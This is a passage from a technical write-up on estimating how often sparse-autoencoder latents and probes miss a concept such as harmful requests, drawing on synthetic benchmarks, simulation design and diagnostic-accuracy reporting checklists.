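Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. A latent for stripes should fire only on the striped bird. The equivalent for text would be two copies of a snippet, one with a harmful request added. Such pairs show whether a feature responds to the concept or to something that usually accompanies it. But whoever writes the requests decides how many are blunt and how many are indirect, so recall on these texts may differ from recall in real traffic.

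### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most detailed artificial test for autoencoders. It has 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees in which a specific feature can be present only if a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent cannot occur together. Features are also correlated in weaker ways, and some are far more common than others. Each activation contains 34 features on average.

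Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders of five designs, each with 4,096 latents. They used fewer latents than there were features because the same is probably true of autoencoders trained on real language models. They matched each latent with the feature whose direction was most similar, and counted the latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. They then calculated each latent's precision, recall and F1 score and averaged these over all latents.

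Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, had the best average F1 score, about 0.88. For a single latent, an F1 score of 0.88 is compatible with any recall from 79% to 100%. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision in these tests.

Probes trained on labelled activations did better, with an average recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.98. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labels to tune each probe's threshold but left the latents' threshold at zero. The probes' average accuracy was 99.98% even though they missed about 3% of a typical feature's occurrences, so accuracy is a poor measure of misses when features are rare.

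The benchmark favours autoencoders in one respect, because every concept in it is a single direction, as the method assumes. The low scores therefore can't be due to concepts with a more complicated form. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so these figures are not estimates of recall in real models.

### Features that an autoencoder never finds

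The averages in *SynthSAEBench* include only features that a latent matched. Since 4,096 latents can match at most 4,096 features, the average recall leaves out at least 12,288 features. If these were included with a recall of zero, the average would be at most 25%.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how many features an autoencoder finds at all, counting a known direction as found if a latent's direction closely matched it. Three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the directions. The autoencoders had as many latents as there were directions, so a lack of latents can't explain the result. When all the directions were equally common, the best design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, while another found only three directions.

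The autoencoders mainly found the most common directions. If they found exactly the most common 9%, those directions would account for about 59% of all occurrences, because the frequencies vary so widely. But the autoencoders would miss every direction present in fewer than about 2.6% of activations. Finding only a small share of the features is therefore a bigger problem for monitoring a rare concept than for describing typical text.

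Matryoshka autoencoders did best in *SynthSAEBench* but were among the three designs that found 7% to 9% of the directions in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. One likely reason is that this test put its directions into only 100 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* approximates the overlap between a direction and its nearest neighbour as √(ln N ÷ D) for N directions in D dimensions, which gives about 2.5 times as much overlap in the 100-dimensional test as in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even their own benchmark has as much overlap as a billion features would have in Gemma-2-2B, so the 9% figure probably comes from an unusually difficult setting.

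If an autoencoder never finds a feature, researchers need a probe or a different autoencoder. If it finds the feature but the latent misses some texts, a lower threshold or a group of latents may recover them. A latent can match a feature's direction well and still miss texts. In the absorption example, the decoder direction of the "starts with S" latent is exactly right, so the latent counts as a match, but it doesn't activate on "short".

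These two problems are easy to confuse because people may label whichever latent comes closest to a concept. A hidden-label test should therefore include some concepts that have no latent of their own. If the closest latent has low true recall, its estimated recall should also be low. The test should also include a perfect detector, whose estimated recall should be 100%.

Chanin used similar controls to test standard measures of autoencoder quality on *SynthSAEBench*, comparing 35 trained autoencoders with a perfect one built from the true features. One measure, spurious correlation removal, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones. Another, based on small classifiers trained on a few latents, was much more closely related to true quality. But for single features, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate for almost all the trained autoencoders, so this measure could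 hardly distinguish between them.

### What a simulation has to vary

A method can do well on artificial data because the data satisfy its assumptions. *CAVA* (2026), which deals with wrongly labelled training images, gives a formula for estimating a detector's precision without true labels. The estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth on synthetic benchmarks but 15 to 57 points too low on benchmarks labelled by people. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, but people's errors were concentrated on ambiguous images.

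A simulation has to vary the concept's prevalence to be informative about real features. In a balanced test, the judge in the running example would seem to need no correction, but at a prevalence of 1% its errors halve the apparent recall. Researchers can lower the prevalence in a labelled corpus by removing positive texts at random, which leaves the feature's recall about the same.

The simulation also has to vary how strongly the detectors share errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models' errors can depend on each other in any way, because the models share training text, benchmarks and alignment methods. It therefore drops the independence assumption and derives ranges instead of single estimates. The simulation should vary shared misses and shared false positives separately as well as together, because their effects on estimated recall can cancel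 out.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* shows how much this can matter. Its simulations had 250 items, 30% of them positive on average, and a judge with 90% recall and 85% specificity. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for the sum of the judge's two error rates, with ten verdicts per item and 250 repeats.

| Correlation between verdicts on an item | Model with independent errors | Beta-binomial model |
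|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 36% |

In a simulation with no correlation, both models would have looked equally reliable. But these simulations kept the prevalence and the judge's error rates fixed, so they don't show how well either model would work on a concept found in 1% of texts.

The judge's specificity should range from perhaps 97% to 99.99%. Some runs should also give the method a slightly wrong specificity, because the Rogan–Gladen correction is so sensitive to that value.

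The tests should vary the number of checked texts from the few hundred that one person can read to the tens of thousands that a language model can judge. The results should also state how many of the checked texts contain the concept.

### Whether anyone has tested features this way

No published study appears to have hidden the labels of a language model concept, estimated a feature's recall with the methods described here, and checked the intervals against the truth. The closest work concerns neurons in an image classifier. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) assigned each neuron its best-fitting ImageNet label. They used all the image labels to calculate the true correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept, then tried to estimate it from a small sample.

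Random samples often contained no image with the concept. When an image-and-text model that takes little compute helped to choose the images, the same accuracy required about a thirtieth as many labels. This held in a simulation and in a small study with paid raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. Combining several ratings by Bayes' rule, instead of by simpler methods such as a majority vote, reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

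These results support importance sampling, but they don't show which method estimates recall best. Correlation depends on false positives as well as misses, and the main measure of success was the average error, not how often the intervals contained the true value. The simulation with noisy labels also flipped labels at random, so difficult images were no more likely to have wrong labels than easy ones. The same neurons and labels could still be used to test estimates of recall.

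Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tested the Hui–Walter latent class method on classifiers for two standard datasets, treating the data as unlabelled. One dataset contains 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant, so malignancy is far more common there than most concepts are in text. When a dataset has only one population, they use a statistical model to divide it into two. The method requires each classifier to have the same error rates in both parts, but this division may separate easy cases from difficult ones, which would make the error rates differ.

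### What to report

STARD-BLCM is a checklist for medical studies that estimate diagnostic accuracy without a gold standard. *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises its main additions to the usual checklist for diagnostic studies: researchers should define the condition they are trying to detect, describe the model and its assumptions, and justify their priors. The table adapts these requirements to features and adds some that are specific to language models.

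| Item | What to report for a feature |
|---|---|
| Concept | The full definition, with rulings on borderline cases such as a novelist's question about poisons |
| Feature and threshold | The model version, the layer, the latent, neuron or probe, and the activation that counts as firing |
| Corpus | The source, dates, sampling method and length of the texts |
| Detectors | The judge's version, prompt and cutoff, the keyword list, and any examples or training data that the detectors share |
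| Checked texts | The number of firing and silent texts, the sampling probabilities, the reason for the sample size, and any texts the judge refused or couldn't settle |
| Assumptions | Which detectors' errors the model treats as independent, and which error rates it treats as equal across corpora |
| Priors | The distribution for each unknown and the evidence behind it |
| Fit | The observed and predicted number of texts for each pattern of results |
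| Sensitivity analyses | The estimated recall under other priors, thresholds, definitions and forms of dependence |

*Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, a study of Q fever in cattle and buffaloes, is a good model for the first item. Two of its tests detect the bacterium's DNA and the third detects antibodies, so the study counts an animal as infected if the bacterium ever entered it and persisted long enough to cause a detectable immune response. The definition of a feature should also make clear whether the detectors respond to harmful intent, dangerous information or merely violent language.

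Researchers often leave out important items on the checklist. *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* (Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 25 studies. These met 81% of the applicable items overall, but only three explained their sample size, and seven didn't test how much the results depended on the priors.

This check is especially important for recall. In the studies with informative priors, the final distribution for a test's sensitivity overlapped with its prior by a median of 61%, compared with 30% for specificity, so the data had changed the sensitivity estimates much less. A feature study could have the same problem, because few texts in a sample contain a rare concept. Showing the prior and final distributions for recall side by side would let readers see how much the data changed the estimate.
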